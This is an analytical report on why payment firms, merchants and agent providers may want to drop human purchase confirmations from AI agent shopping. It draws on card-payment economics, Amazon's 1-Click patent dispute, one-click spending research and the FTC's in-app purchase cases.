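# Commercial pressure to remove confirmations from AI agent purchases, and what payment regulation teaches

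## How a purchase is confirmed and who gains when a step is removed

Agentic commerce is buying in which an AI agent searches for goods, chooses among them or pays for them on a person's behalf. An agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps with some freedom to decide how. The trade is still small. *Encoding trust*, published by the card network Mastercard in May 2026, puts agents' share of worldwide online commerce at about 0.4% by volume and 0.2% by value.

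Most of these agents stop before paying and ask the buyer for confirmation, which means approving a particular purchase at a particular price. Confirmation is a form of friction, the payments industry's term for any step, delay or effort between wanting to buy and paying. Sellers and payment firms have argued over friction for as long as people have shopped online, because every added step makes some shoppers give up, and many of the firms that influence these steps earn money only when the shopper finishes. Whether agents keep asking for confirmation will depend a good deal on what each firm earns from a completed sale and which firm pays when an order is wrong.

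### From basket to settlement

Suppose a shopper puts a $100 pair of shoes in an online basket, picks a card and presses the pay button. The merchant's checkout page sends the card details to a payment processor, a firm that moves payment messages for the merchant. The processor forwards them to the acquirer, the bank that takes card payments for the merchant. The acquirer sends a request over a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave the shopper the card. The issuer checks that the account is open and has enough money or credit, looks for signs of fraud, and sends a yes or no back along the same route. Mastercard put its network's average response time at 130 milliseconds, according to *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*, a tutorial from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia (Herbst-Murphy, 2013).

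The payments industry calls this exchange authorisation. The name is confusing because the issuer does the authorising, after the buyer has finished their part by pressing the button.

No money has moved yet. The merchant stores a record of the sale and sends its records to the acquirer in batches, typically at least once a day. In a stage called clearing, the network sorts millions of these records by issuer and sends each issuer its own. The issuer uses them to post the charge to the buyer's statement and, later, to handle any dispute. The issuer then pays the acquirer, which is called settlement. Clearing and settlement together usually take one to three business days, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of the US Congress, *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024). The acquirer often credits the merchant sooner, in effect making a short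 loan. If the acquirer expects many chargebacks (card payments reversed after the buyer disputes them), it holds some of the merchant's money in reserve.

In the Congressional Research Service's example, the merchant pays a 3% fee on a $100 sale and keeps $97. The other firms split the $3. The largest part, called interchange, goes to the issuer, although the network sets the amount. The network takes roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of the sale, and most of the remaining fee goes to the processor.

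An agent adds at least one firm to this chain, the agent's provider, and often a wallet as well. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes the April 2026 launch of agent payments in Link, a wallet run by the payment processor Stripe. The buyer first gives an agent access to the wallet. When the agent finds something to buy, it creates a spend request that explains what the money is for. The buyer gets a notification and approves the request. Link then gives the agent a one-time card number or a payment token, which Link can restrict by amount, currency and merchant. The agent uses this to pay the shop and never sees the buyer's real card. A payment with a one-time card goes through the acquirer, network and issuer as usual.

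In an ordinary checkout, the buyer approves the order on the merchant's page, which shows the merchant's own picture, size and delivery date. In the wallet, the buyer instead approves an amount, a seller and the agent's description of the purchase. If the agent misunderstood which shoes the buyer wanted, its description may repeat the mistake.

### Who is paying, what they want, and what anyone can prove

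A step at checkout can serve three purposes. Authentication checks that the person paying is the account holder, whatever they are buying. Confirmation shows that this person wants this item at this price. Evidence is a record that someone else can examine months later if the buyer disputes the charge. Designers often combine all three on one screen, which makes it easy to assume that a system that does one well also does the others well.

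Confirming a purchase, authenticating the buyer and keeping a record of consent are separate steps, and one can succeed when another fails. A thief who reads the order page carefully and presses "pay now" with a stolen card has confirmed the purchase but should fail authentication. A buyer who unlocks a phone with a fingerprint and then taps the wrong size has passed authentication but approved something they did not want. A customer who tells a shop assistant over the telephone to charge the card on file has arguably done everything right, but the shop will struggle to prove it without a recording.

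When an agent does the buying, the common failure is likely to be a purchase that the genuine payer did not want. EMVCo, the standards body that the card networks own, published a draft framework on this problem in September 2026. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a buyer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. If the agent places three orders of $70 and a fourth of $95, it will have spent $305, which is more than the buyer allowed. The card credential is still valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong, so an issuer that checks only the credential and the balance will approve the fourth order. EMVCo proposes a shared service in which payment firms could register and look up what the consumer authorised, before and after a transaction. This would help with evidence and with limits that a computer can check, such as a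 monthly total, but it would not show whether the buyer wanted a particular item.

European law already treats consent and authentication as separate matters. Under the EU's payment services directive, as quoted in a published answer from the European Banking Authority, a payment without the payer's consent is unauthorised. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, the provider must prove that it authenticated the transaction and recorded it accurately. Under British rules, a record of the card's use does not necessarily prove by itself that the payer authorised the payment. Even an accurate log of a successful check may therefore not establish that the payer consented.

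Consumer law has a separate rule on confirmation. *CJEU considers what an online order button should tell consumers*, a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that traders in the EU and Britain who take orders through a button must label it "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear, usually "Pay now". Inside Privacy's *CJEU clarifies online order buttons must indicate that the consumer is assuming* describes a case about a tenant who hired an agency online to enforce rights against a landlord. The tenant, whose identity was not in doubt, ticked a box to accept the contract and clicked to order, but the button did not mention the fee. Under the EU directive, a consumer who orders through a button without the required wording is not bound by the contract.

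Strong customer authentication, the European rule that requires two independent factors for an electronic payment, only partly overlaps with confirmation. In Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, payments lawyer David Tilbury explains that the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee. A prompt that shows "€100 to a shoe shop" meets that requirement even though it doesn't identify the shoes.

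### What each party earns from a finished sale

Merchants gain the most when removing a step saves a sale, and they usually complain the loudest about friction. EuroCommerce (2024), the association of European retailers, told EU lawmakers that without changes to the authentication rules "a significant number of legitimate online transactions" would go on failing unnecessarily. That complaint predates shopping agents, but agents may also push merchants to compete on having less friction. PYMNTS's *Why Checkout Could Become AI Agents New Front Door* predicts that an agent comparing two merchants may favour the one with fewer authentication barriers. If so, a shop that keeps a step could lose the order before any person has seen the shop. This is a trade-press forecast with no measurements to support it, but it is plausible because a program that has to finish a task will tend to do so where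 it can.

Processors charge per transaction, so they earn more when shoppers complete more purchases. PayPal's US rate in the Congressional Research Service's briefing was 2.99% plus 49 cents, so it would collect $3.48 on the $100 shoes and nothing if the shopper abandoned the basket. When Stripe announced that Meta's personal agent Muse would use its Link wallet, it promoted Link to businesses by citing its higher conversion rate, the share of shoppers starting a purchase who complete it.

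The network's cut of the same order is perhaps 14 cents, but it collects that on a huge number of orders. Visa's *Build a future where we trust AI agents to shop and buy* promises merchants that the company's agent payments will bring less friction and fewer abandoned carts. But a network also depends on future sales, and a scandal over agents would cost it far more than its fee on one order. Mastercard warns that buyers will judge autonomous purchasing by its first mistakes, and that firms may bring back approval steps after an unwanted substitution or a hidden fee.

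Issuers have reasons both to remove confirmation steps and to keep them. US banks collected nearly $66 billion in interchange in 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Credit and Debit Card Fees Collected by Banks Rose in 2025* (2026), and they collect it only on payments that go through. But at 1.65% plus ten cents, a rate Visa set in 2023 for one type of credit card at large retailers, an issuer earns only $1.75 on the $100 shoes. It would need about 57 such orders to recover a single $100 loss. The law firm Freshfields (2026) points out that banks may also lose their direct relationship with customers as agents come to stand between buyer and seller. An approval screen in the bank's own app is one of the places where that relationship still exists, so an issuer may prefer to keep a step for reasons that have little to do with fraud.

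The agent provider's interest is the hardest to determine, because its earnings depend on contracts that differ from firm to firm. It might earn a commission on each sale, a subscription fee, or payment for steering buyers. In *What happens to payments when AI becomes the shopper?*, Sheikrojan expects agents to also choose the payment method, based partly on any incentives that platforms have negotiated with payment providers, and to avoid methods that add friction. Sheikrojan works for Signifyd, which sells fraud protection to merchants and benefits when they worry about fraud, but the mechanism is plausible. A provider that advertises an agent able to shop for people has a reason to dislike interruptions, whatever its business model.

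Buyers save time when a step is removed, but they seem to want the step. In the survey that Mastercard cites, of 26,000 people in 16 countries, 9% were open to an agent that buys independently within limits they set. Forestell (2026), in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*, reports that 23% of US consumers trust generative AI to handle payments for them, and that 61% do when Visa secures the transaction. Forestell is Visa's product chief and Visa commissioned the poll, so the second number deserves less weight than the first. People also act differently from their survey answers once a service is convenient, but the wish to drop the approval still comes mainly from the selling side.

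### The case for fewer approvals

The payments industry has been fairly open about wanting to remove human approval at checkout. Mastercard says that bringing the user back at checkout preserves a clear signal of legitimacy but "limits autonomy". In the next phase, it says, approval "shifts upstream": the person sets conditions in advance, and automated checks of identity, permission and intent replace human approval at checkout. Constellation Research's *How Stripe sees agentic commerce developing* (2026) covered an analysts' day in New York where Danny Smith of Stripe said that "agents expect a frictionless checkout" and gave 800 milliseconds as an example of too long a wait. A colleague, Jennifer Lee, said of the future of agent purchases that "humans won't be in the loop".

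Stripe's products are slowly moving the same way. At launch, buyers had to review every spend request in Link, and Hill wrote that the company planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could act without further approval. *Give your agent a wallet you control*, Link's product page, now offers people the option to approve each purchase or to "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". On Muse, buyers still approve the total of every purchase in the chat. The same wallet therefore supports both arrangements, and whoever builds the agent and sets the default may well decide which one applies.

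Confirmations have not yet disappeared. Forestell writes that the vast majority of deployments keep a human in the loop, though more autonomous pilots are gaining momentum. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* quotes another Visa executive, Rubail Birwadker, as saying that the human in the loop will be around for some time yet. Stripe's founders describe five levels of agentic commerce in their annual letter, which Payments Dive summarised in February 2026. At the fifth, an agent buys a child's school supplies using the calendar and past budgets, with no instruction at all. The founders place the industry on the edge of the first and second levels. These statements are good evidence that the industry is moving towards purchases without confirmation, but poor evidence of when it will get there. Forestell wants buyers to have reliable experience of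 approved purchases "before leaping into fully autonomous agentic commerce", which implies that buyers will stop needing confirmations as they gain experience.

The best argument for fewer approvals is that they make agents more useful. Tilbury argues that if an agent seeks confirmation for every small action, agentic commerce becomes no different from a manual checkout. This argument is sound but incomplete. Someone who delegates a weekly grocery order of forty items and gets forty prompts has saved no time and would be better off using the shop's website. As Tilbury also says, a badly designed consent process leads to abandoned carts, and then the person doesn't get the groceries either.

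But the argument applies to asking at every small action, and much less to asking once at the end, with the full basket and the total on the screen. Most of the labour in shopping is searching, comparing and filling in forms, so an agent that does all of that and then asks for one tap has still done most of the work. Asking for approval also doesn't have to slow the checkout. A person can't read and approve an order in 800 milliseconds, but in Link's design the person approves before the agent receives anything to pay with, so the agent can then go through the merchant's checkout as fast as the merchant likes. The harder case is a purchase that the buyer wants made while they are asleep or busy, such as a rebooked flight or a ticket that sells out in a minute, where even one tap may be too many.

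*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, draws a related distinction between agents whose decisions the consumer confirms at every step and agents that transact autonomously. It recommends that regulators apply different rules to each.

### The merchant's arithmetic

A merchant deciding whether to keep a step can set what the step costs against what it saves. It pays the merchant to remove the step when

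(share of sales the step loses × margin per sale) > (share of wrong orders the step prevents × loss to the merchant per wrong order)

In an invented example, a shop has 100,000 checkouts, and a confirmation screen makes 3% of buyers give up. The shop loses 3,000 sales at a margin of $18 each, or $54,000. The screen also prevents wrong orders equal to 0.2% of checkouts, or 200 orders. Each would have cost the shop $75 in postage, unsaleable returns, dispute fees and staff time, so the screen saves $15,000. Removing it leaves the shop $39,000 better off. The shop would gain from removing the screen as long as it prevented fewer than 720 wrong orders, or 0.72% of checkouts, because 720 × $75 is $54,000.

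That calculation assumes that buyers dispute every wrong order. Many won't, because they miss the charge on their statement or decide that disputing it isn't worth an afternoon. If buyers dispute only a third of wrong orders, the shop's average loss per wrong order falls from $75 to $25, the screen's saving shrinks to $5,000, and removing the screen is profitable until wrong orders reach 2.16%. These figures still overstate the screen's benefit, because the shop keeps its $18 margin on each wrong order that nobody disputes. Including that margin lowers the average loss to $13 and raises the break-even point to about 4.15%.

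The buyers bear the rest. At the original rate of 0.2%, about 133 buyers of the $100 shoes say nothing. If an unwanted pair has no value to them, they lose about $13,300 in total.

| Whose losses count | Average loss per wrong order | Removal pays until wrong orders reach |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's, every wrong order disputed | $75 | 0.72% |
| Merchant's, a third disputed | $25 | 2.16% |
| Merchant's, a third disputed, margin kept on the rest | $13 | 4.15% |
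| Merchant's and buyers' together, a third disputed | about $80 | 0.68% |

If 0.2% of orders are wrong, the shop is right to drop the confirmation screen, because wrong orders cost the shop and its buyers about $16,000 in total, while the screen costs $54,000 in margin. A merchant who removes a step therefore isn't necessarily exploiting anyone. Between 0.68% and 4.15%, the shop gains from dropping the screen, but its customers lose more than it gains. At 2%, the shop gains $28,000 and its customers lose about $133,000.

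Agents could change several of these numbers. An agent can add mistakes to the shopper's own, and Tilbury's examples are over-ordering, paying the wrong merchant and misreading the instruction. These mistakes raise the share of wrong orders a confirmation would prevent. Agents may also raise the share of sales that a confirmation loses, because a notification that arrives an hour after the request is easy to ignore. The merchant may also no longer decide whether to require a confirmation. When the approval happens inside the agent or the wallet, the provider decides, and it weighs its commission, rather than the merchant's margin, against its own losses from wrong orders. Tilbury notes that there is no guidance yet on who is liable when an agent gets a purchase wrong. A provider that earns a commission and bears none of the loss gains by removing any step that loses it even one sale. Tilbury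 wants contracts between financial firms and retailers to set out how the parties share the losses from an agent's mistakes, which would give the provider a loss to weigh against its commission.

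## Amazon's one-click checkout

Amazon began letting returning customers buy with a single click in September 1997, according to the company's announcement (Amazon, 1999). It obtained a US patent on the method in 1999. Until the patent expired in 2017, other American shops had to buy a licence, keep at least one more step in their checkouts or risk a lawsuit. One-click ordering is an early case of a seller removing steps from a purchase. A court also ordered a rival to add a step, but did so to protect Amazon's patent rather than the rival's customers.

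### What the patent covered

*Method and system for placing a purchase order via a communications network* (Hartman, Bezos and colleagues, 1999; US patent 5,960,411) describes the drawbacks of the shopping cart for a customer who wanted one item. The customer had to add the item to the cart, say they had finished, wait for an order page, check or retype an address and card number, and then confirm. This could take much more effort than choosing the item. It also sent the card details over the internet with each order, which made many people nervous at the time.

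In the patented method, the shop stores the customer's address and card details, often from an earlier order. It also places a cookie, a small identifying file, in the customer's browser. When that browser requests a product page, the shop's server uses the cookie to find the customer last associated with that computer and adds an order button to the page. Clicking the button sends the cookie's identifier and a request for the item. The server then combines the request with the stored details to create an order. The patent also covers single actions other than a click, such as a spoken command or pressing a button on a television remote control.

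The one-click design still included several checks. The product page could show the customer's name, a label such as "at home" for the address, and the last five digits of the card. After the click, a second page confirmed the order and let the buyer review and change it. The server could also combine orders placed close together, within 90 minutes in the patent's example, into one shipment. Because a book takes time to leave a warehouse, a buyer who clicked by mistake had some chance to correct the order. The patent's main reason for combining orders was to save on shipping, and a seller can much more easily keep a delay that saves money than one that reduces sales.

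The method weakened authentication more than confirmation. A cookie identifies a browser, so anyone at the computer can click the button. Hartman and colleagues warned that customers might not want the feature on a shared computer. They suggested requiring a login to see or change the delivery address. A child or flatmate could then still order a book on the account holder's card, but would have trouble sending it anywhere except the account holder's home.

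### Barnes & Noble's second click

The online bookseller barnesandnoble.com had introduced a similar button, Express Lane, in May 1998, with the text "Buy it now with just 1 click!" Amazon sued in October 1999, about three weeks after receiving the patent. On 1 December, Judge Marsha Pechman ordered barnesandnoble.com to stop using Express Lane in that form until trial (*Amazon.com, Inc. v. Barnesandnoble.com, Inc.*, 1999).

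According to the order, Barnes & Noble could avoid infringing the patent "by simply requiring users to take an additional action to confirm orders". According to the law firm Harness IP (2024), the bookseller did this by adding a second click. Publishers Weekly's *Amazon wins first round in patent battle* (1999) reported that the new system, called "express checkout", would start within days.

Amazon's argument depended on the commercial value of having no confirmation. Its expert witness, Eric Johnson of Columbia Business School, testified that removing extra confirmations made customers more likely to complete their purchases. Barnes & Noble's chief information officer testified that customers abandoned more than half of the carts they started. Judge Pechman accepted that Amazon would lose a valuable way to stand out if Barnes & Noble could offer the same button. But apart from the work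 of changing the site, the only harm Barnes & Noble gave evidence of was more calls to customer service. It did not estimate how many sales a second click would lose.

A federal appeals court lifted the order on 14 February 2001. Judge Clevenger wrote in *Amazon.com, Inc. v. Barnesandnoble.com, Inc.* (2001) that Express Lane probably infringed the patent, but that there was serious doubt about whether the patent was valid. One reason for the doubt was that in the mid-1990s, subscribers to the online service CompuServe could type in a stock symbol and buy a price chart for 50 cents with one click. The court left validity to be decided at trial, but the companies settled first, in March 2002, on terms they refused to disclose (Information Age, 2002).

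Clevenger also noted that Amazon had submitted no evidence that 1-Click explained its commercial success or reduced the number of abandoned carts. After more than a year in court, neither company had shown how the disputed checkout step affected sales.

### Licences, expiry and saved cards

Apple licensed Amazon's one-click patent in September 2000 as part of a wider exchange of patent rights, reportedly for $1 million (Harness IP). It used the feature across its online store and, on the same day, began selling iMovie 2 software as a one-click download for $49 (Apple, 2000). A download arrives at once, so the buyer has no time to reconsider before delivery, as they would with a parcel. Apple later used one-click buying in iTunes and the App Store, where a mistaken tap could be harder to undo.

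The patent applied only in the United States and expired in September 2017. Quartz's *A patent that helped Amazon take over online commerce is about to expire* said that any novice programmer could build one-click checkout. Magento, which makes software for online shops, offered its own version that December, and Shopify was another early adopter.

Even so, some shops kept the second click after the law allowed them to remove it. In 2023, *Why Hasn't One-Click Checkout Gained Much Traction Beyond Amazon?*, in the trade publication RetailWire, discussed why so few other shops had succeeded with the feature. One likely reason is that a shop needs the customer's details before it can offer one-click buying, and people don't want to register with a shop they use once a year. Wallets such as Stripe's Link get around this by saving a card once and offering it at many shops. The industry calls the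 saved card details a stored credential.

### What customers spent

The most detailed evidence comes from an Asian retailer that specialises in goods such as shoes and clothes. Amazon's patent didn't apply to the retailer, which launched one-click buying in January 2017. In *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases*, Unal and Park (2021) studied 977 customers who signed up between January and September of that year, using purchase records from January 2016 to August 2018.

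Customers who signed up had already been spending $14.98 a month, against $6.21 for those who never did, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mislead. Unal and Park therefore estimated each customer's likelihood of signing up from 72 variables built from past purchases, browsing, age, address and similar data. They then paired each adopter with a non-adopter who had been about equally likely to sign up, which gave 801 pairs. In the year before, the paired adopters spent $11.61 a month and their matches $11.17. In the year after, they spent $17.32 and $12.50, so adopters' spending rose by $4.38 a month more than their matches' did.

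The researchers' main estimate is that spending rose 17.4% over 12 months. It comes from a machine-learning method that averages thousands of decision trees and adjusts for remaining differences between customers. *Management Science* published a revised version of *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* in 2023, and a Cornell University summary, *One-click checkout increases spending and engagement, shows study* (Lee, 2023), gives noticeably different numbers.

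| Estimated change after sign-up | First 3 months | First 6 months | 12 months | Published version, 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | +29.7% | +23.4% | +17.4% | +28.5% |
| Number of orders | +8.3% | +5.1% | +5.1% | +43% |
| Items per order | +9.4% | +7.3% | +6.2% | not given |
| Items in total | not given | not given | not given | +36% |

The size of the rise in spending is uncertain partly because of how it was calculated. The working paper measures changes in logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so Unal and Park added 1 to every monthly figure. The paired adopters had averaged 0.35 orders a month, so at least 65% of their months had no order. With so many zeros, the percentage depends partly on the unit, and would have been different in cents than in dollars. Without logarithms, the estimated rise is $3.48 a month, or about 30% of what the adopters had spent before. Together,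 the two estimates suggest a rise of between 17% and 30%.

How much of the increase came from more orders rather than bigger baskets is less certain. In the working paper, the two contribute about equally. In the published figures, orders rise faster than items, and items rise faster than spending, so customers seem to have bought more often but slightly less each time. Stripe's *One-click checkout 101* lists support for "smaller, more frequent purchases" among the feature's benefits, along with fewer abandoned carts. Stripe sells checkout pages, so it has a commercial interest in these claims, but the first fits the published figures.

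The effect shrank over the year but didn't disappear. A simpler regression in the working paper shows a rise of about 43% in the first three months and 32% in months seven to twelve.

The main weakness is that customers chose to sign up. Someone furnishing a new flat or expecting a baby might register because they are about to buy a lot, and no record of past purchases would reveal that. Unal and Park also compared early adopters with people who signed up a few months later, and found a similar three-month rise of 28.4%. That comparison accounts for lasting differences between people who like one-click buying and people who don't, but not for people signing up just when they plan to shop. Unal and Park calculated that an unmeasured factor that raised the odds of signing up by about 80% could make the result statistically insignificant. A plan to shop could plausibly raise the odds that much,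 so the true effect of one-click buying may be smaller than the estimates.

Skipped steps also can't directly explain the whole rise, because adopters used one-click for only 51% of their later orders and the ordinary checkout for the rest. They also visited the website more often, by 18.5% in the working paper's estimate and 7% in the published one. Unal and Park conclude that an easier checkout makes people use the shop more. If so, many of the extra purchases came from extra visits rather than from shoppers who would otherwise have changed their minds on a confirmation page.

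### Wanted and regretted purchases

A rise in spending doesn't show whether customers are better off. One-click buying may help a shopper who would otherwise have given up on a coat at the address form, or it may lead a shopper to buy a coat too quickly and regret it. The retailer records the same extra sale in both cases. Some of the extra sales may also have come from other retailers. Unal and Park found no fall in adopters' spending at the retailer's own physical shops, and they suggest that competitors may have lost the sales. In that case, customers' total spending may have risen by much less than their spending at this retailer.

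Abandoned carts are weak evidence of frustrated demand, although sellers often cite them as proof. People also use carts to compare prices or to list things they might buy one day.

Returns are the closest thing in the data to a measure of regret. Over 12 months, the number of products that adopters returned rose by 1.4%, and the share of their purchases that they returned rose by 0.8%. Unal and Park call this limited evidence of impulse buying, since purchases rose by much more. But these percentages also come from adding 1 and taking logarithms, and most customers return nothing in most months. A 1.4% rise on that scale could mean that one customer in fifty returns one item in a month instead of none. By the same conversion, the 5.1% rise in orders would be about one customer in fourteen placing an order instead of none. That is roughly one extra return for every three or four extra orders.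 Customers at this shop had returned 1.57 items for every 5.28 purchases in the year before, so the extra orders seem to have been returned at about the usual rate.

Other details suggest that customers wanted most of what they bought. Spending rose more among people who tended to buy the same things again than among those who liked to try new products, and people are less likely to regret restocking a familiar item. The rise also lasted at least a year, and people who kept regretting their purchases would presumably have stopped.

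However, much regret doesn't show up in returns. The paired adopters' orders averaged a little over $30, and many people will keep a disappointing $30 shirt rather than send it back. All 977 adopters also stayed registered until the end of the data, so the sample may have left out customers who disliked the feature and switched it off, the people most likely to have regretted using it.

One-click buying could also harm customers even if no single purchase is a mistake. Unal and Park describe a 2003 experiment by Dutta, Jarvenpaa and Tomak in which people who paid in one step remembered their past spending less well than people who paid in several. A customer may be happy with every item and still be dismayed by the monthly total. Confirming each order might not prevent this, but showing a running total on the order page might. The evidence gives little support to the view that one-click buying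 mainly tricks people into buying things they don't want, but it leaves open whether they spend more than they mean to.

All of this evidence concerns people who chose the item themselves. The appeals court read the patent as placing the single action immediately after a display of information about the item. The patent doesn't require that display to include the price, but a product page normally shows it. The button removed the cart, the forms and the review page, but the remaining click was still a confirmation, because the buyer was looking at a particular product when they clicked.

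An agent that finds a coat, shows it with the total price and waits for one tap requires about as much from the buyer as Amazon's one-click button did. Amazon's figures give some reason to think that such a purchase can be quick without producing many more returns. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that chooses and pays for the coat on its own, because the buyer may not see the coat until it arrives.

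## In-app purchases and charges nobody approved

People using Amazon's one-click button were usually spending their own money, but in children's mobile games, the child often made the purchase and a parent paid. Many of these games are free to install but sell virtual items during play, known as in-app purchases. When a child bought some, the app store charged the parent's account. Parents complained about millions of dollars in charges they had not approved. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, reached settlements with Apple and Google in 2014 and won a court ruling against Amazon in 2016.

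### What a password allowed

A single in-app purchase could cost as much as $99.99 in Apple's store and $200 in Google's. Apple, Google and Amazon each kept about 30% of the price. Some games made it hard for a child to tell real money from play money. In Ice Age Village, a game in Amazon's store, players could spend "coins" and "acorns" at no cost, then buy more of them with real money on a screen that looked much the same. Parents told Amazon that even children who couldn't read had run up charges by pressing buttons at random, according to the FTC (2014).

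After a parent typed a password to install a game from Apple's store, a child could buy items in the game for 15 minutes without a password. In March 2011, Apple began asking for the password again at the first in-app purchase, but entering it started another 15 minutes, which Apple didn't disclose in the prompt. The FTC alleged that Apple often didn't explain that entering the password would complete a purchase at all. A parent who typed the password and handed the phone back could unknowingly approve 15 minutes of unlimited spending. One girl spent $2,600 in the game Tap Pet Hotel.

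Google and Amazon began with no password at all for in-app purchases. Both added prompts later, with similar gaps.

| | Apple | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | Password for installing a game also allowed 15 minutes of purchases | No password (2011) | No password (November 2011) |
| After early changes | Password at first purchase, then 15 free minutes (March 2011) | Password, then 30 free minutes (mid- to late 2012) | Password above $20 (March 2012), then for some other charges, often followed by 15 minutes to an hour without one (early 2013) |
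| Account holders told or given a choice | Deadline of 31 March 2014 | 30-minute period made optional (March 2014) | June 2014, on newer devices |
| Refunds | At least $32.5 million | At least $19 million | Claims open on more than $70 million of charges |

The password prompts worked better as authentication than as confirmation. A child who didn't know the password had to fetch a parent, but the parent learned little about what they were approving. According to the FTC, Google's prompt required the password and a tap on "confirm" but didn't mention a charge.

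### What the companies knew, and why they waited

Apple had received more than 10,000 complaints by March 2011, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen wrote in a statement published with the Federal Register's *Apple Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2014). Newspapers had covered the problem that winter. Apple changed some screens and gave refunds, but left the 15-minute period out of the prompt for almost three more years.

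According to the FTC, an Amazon project manager wrote within a month of the launch that parents were "excluded from the buying process for these apps". In December 2011, staff called the situation a "near house on fire". Amazon responded by requiring a password for purchases above $20, which seems to have been aimed more at the complaints than at the charges. One employee observed that parents would be more easily upset by a $99 purchase without a password than by a $20 one. By July 2012, staff were again comparing the situation to a house on fire.

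The FTC (2014) alleged that Google's employees called the charges "friendly fraud" and "family fraud", and described them as a leading source of refund requests. Friendly fraud usually means a dispute by a buyer who did make the purchase, so the term implied that the family was at fault. Google sent parents who wanted a refund to the game's developer first. The FTC was building a case and had good reason to pick the most damaging quotations, but the slow sequence of changes supports the same conclusion.

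The 30% commission gave the stores a reason to wait. Suppose a store keeps 30 cents of each dollar charged without approval, passes 70 cents to the developer, and refunds the whole dollar itself when a parent complains. It makes money as long as it refunds fewer than 30% of these charges. If it can take back the developer's share, it never loses money on the charges, though it still has to pay support staff and may lose customers.

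The FTC's commissioners disagreed about whether the risk of losing customers was enough to make Apple act. Joshua Wright, who dissented, argued that Apple earned most of its money from devices and had more than enough incentive to tell customers about the 15-minute period. Edith Ramirez, the chair, and Julie Brill replied that many customers didn't understand in-app charges and couldn't easily leave Apple, because phone contracts typically lasted two years. The long delay after the first 10,000 complaints supports Ramirez and Brill.

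Apple and Google settled, so only Amazon had to defend its design in court. It argued that customers preferred a seamless experience, so not requiring a password was a benefit. Judge John Coughenour answered that a store could offer a smooth experience and still ask permission. He added, in a passage the FTC quotes, that one clear request at the start might even be more seamless than Amazon's unpredictable prompts.

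### The unfairness test

US law prohibits unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended harm.

An injury can be substantial if many people each lose a little. Coughenour found the injury substantial based on the millions of dollars billed, the thousands of complaints and the time parents spent seeking refunds. He also noted that 1,573 customers had asked for refunds and received none, according to Carrier Management (2016). Amazon argued that its generous refunds meant customers had suffered no injury. Coughenour disagreed because many customers probably never noticed the charges and Amazon's stated policy was that in-app purchases were final.

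In the Apple case, Wright thought the injury was too small to count, because even 200,000 complaints would amount to only four per million app downloads. Ramirez and Brill answered that having a vast number of customers doesn't entitle a company to injure tens of thousands of them. Their argument is better, because the download count includes all apps, even weather apps and calculators, and most of them had nothing to do with children's purchases.

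The dispute over whether parents could have avoided the charges was closer. Apple's terms and conditions mentioned the 15-minute period, the company emailed receipts, and parents could switch in-app purchases off. Wright argued that anyone asked for a password should realise they are authorising something. This is a fair point about a parent who has already had one surprising bill, but it is much weaker for the first bill, because a parent who knowingly approves one purchase has no reason to suspect that they are also approving purchases for the next 15 minutes. Coughenour found it unreasonable to expect customers to anticipate charges in apps labelled "FREE".

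Wright estimated the benefit of a warning at about one cent per transaction. He assumed $325 million in unauthorised purchases, which was ten times the settlement and about 0.08% of Apple's device sales over five years. He then multiplied that percentage by $11.95, his value for the half hour a parent might spend getting a refund. On these assumptions, a warning would do more harm than good if it annoyed other customers by more than a cent's worth per transaction.

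The answer depends heavily on using device sales as the base. By Wright's own estimate, the same purchases were 4.6% of App Store sales, and using that share raises the break-even annoyance to about 58 cents. The calculation also assumes that every parent got a refund, so it leaves out the $50 lost by a parent who never noticed a $50 charge. And the order required Apple to show the warning as little as once per device. Ohlhausen objected more simply that the FTC should weigh the harm from a missing warning against the benefits of leaving it out, not against the benefits of owning an iPhone.

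### Consent to every charge, but not a prompt for every charge

The Apple settlement required "express, informed consent" before any in-app charge. The person consenting had to take an action that clearly authorised the charge, such as entering a password, close to both the purchase and a conspicuous explanation of what they were agreeing to. Apple also had to design this step so that the person was likely to be the account holder and not the child. Google accepted a similar requirement, and Coughenour held Amazon liable for all in-app charges made without express, informed authorisation, as ABA Journal's *Judge says Amazon must refund parents for in-app purchases made by children* reported.

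Every charge therefore needs consent, but one act of consent can cover several charges. The FTC let Apple keep its 15-minute period as long as Apple told account holders about it and let them withdraw consent to future charges. Amazon's June 2014 design went further by asking the account holder, before the first in-app purchase, whether to require a password for every later purchase or for none, according to National Law Review's *FTC Prevails in Action against Amazon for Unlawfully Billing Parents* (2016). Coughenour thought this sufficient and refused to order further changes. By November 2016 all three companies required either a password or a deliberate choice to buy without one, the Associated Press reported.

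### Epic Games and Amazon Prime

The FTC applied the same principle to Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. It alleged that the game's confusing button layout led players of all ages to buy items by pressing a single button, and that children could buy without a parent's consent. Amazon's one-click customers also bought with a single press, but they knew what the button was for. The FTC also alleged that Epic locked the accounts of players who disputed charges with their card companies. A player with a collection of costumes might well accept a $10 charge to avoid losing access to them.

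Epic agreed in December 2022 to pay $245 million for refunds. The order prohibits Epic from charging users without their affirmative, express, informed consent or through dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure users. According to Venable (2022), Epic must also make cancelling a charge as simple as making one, and can't lock an account over a dispute. Epic changed Fortnite, Rocket League and Fall Guys so that buying is clearer and takes longer, according to MCV's *The FTC has ordered Epic Games to pay $245 million to consumers*.

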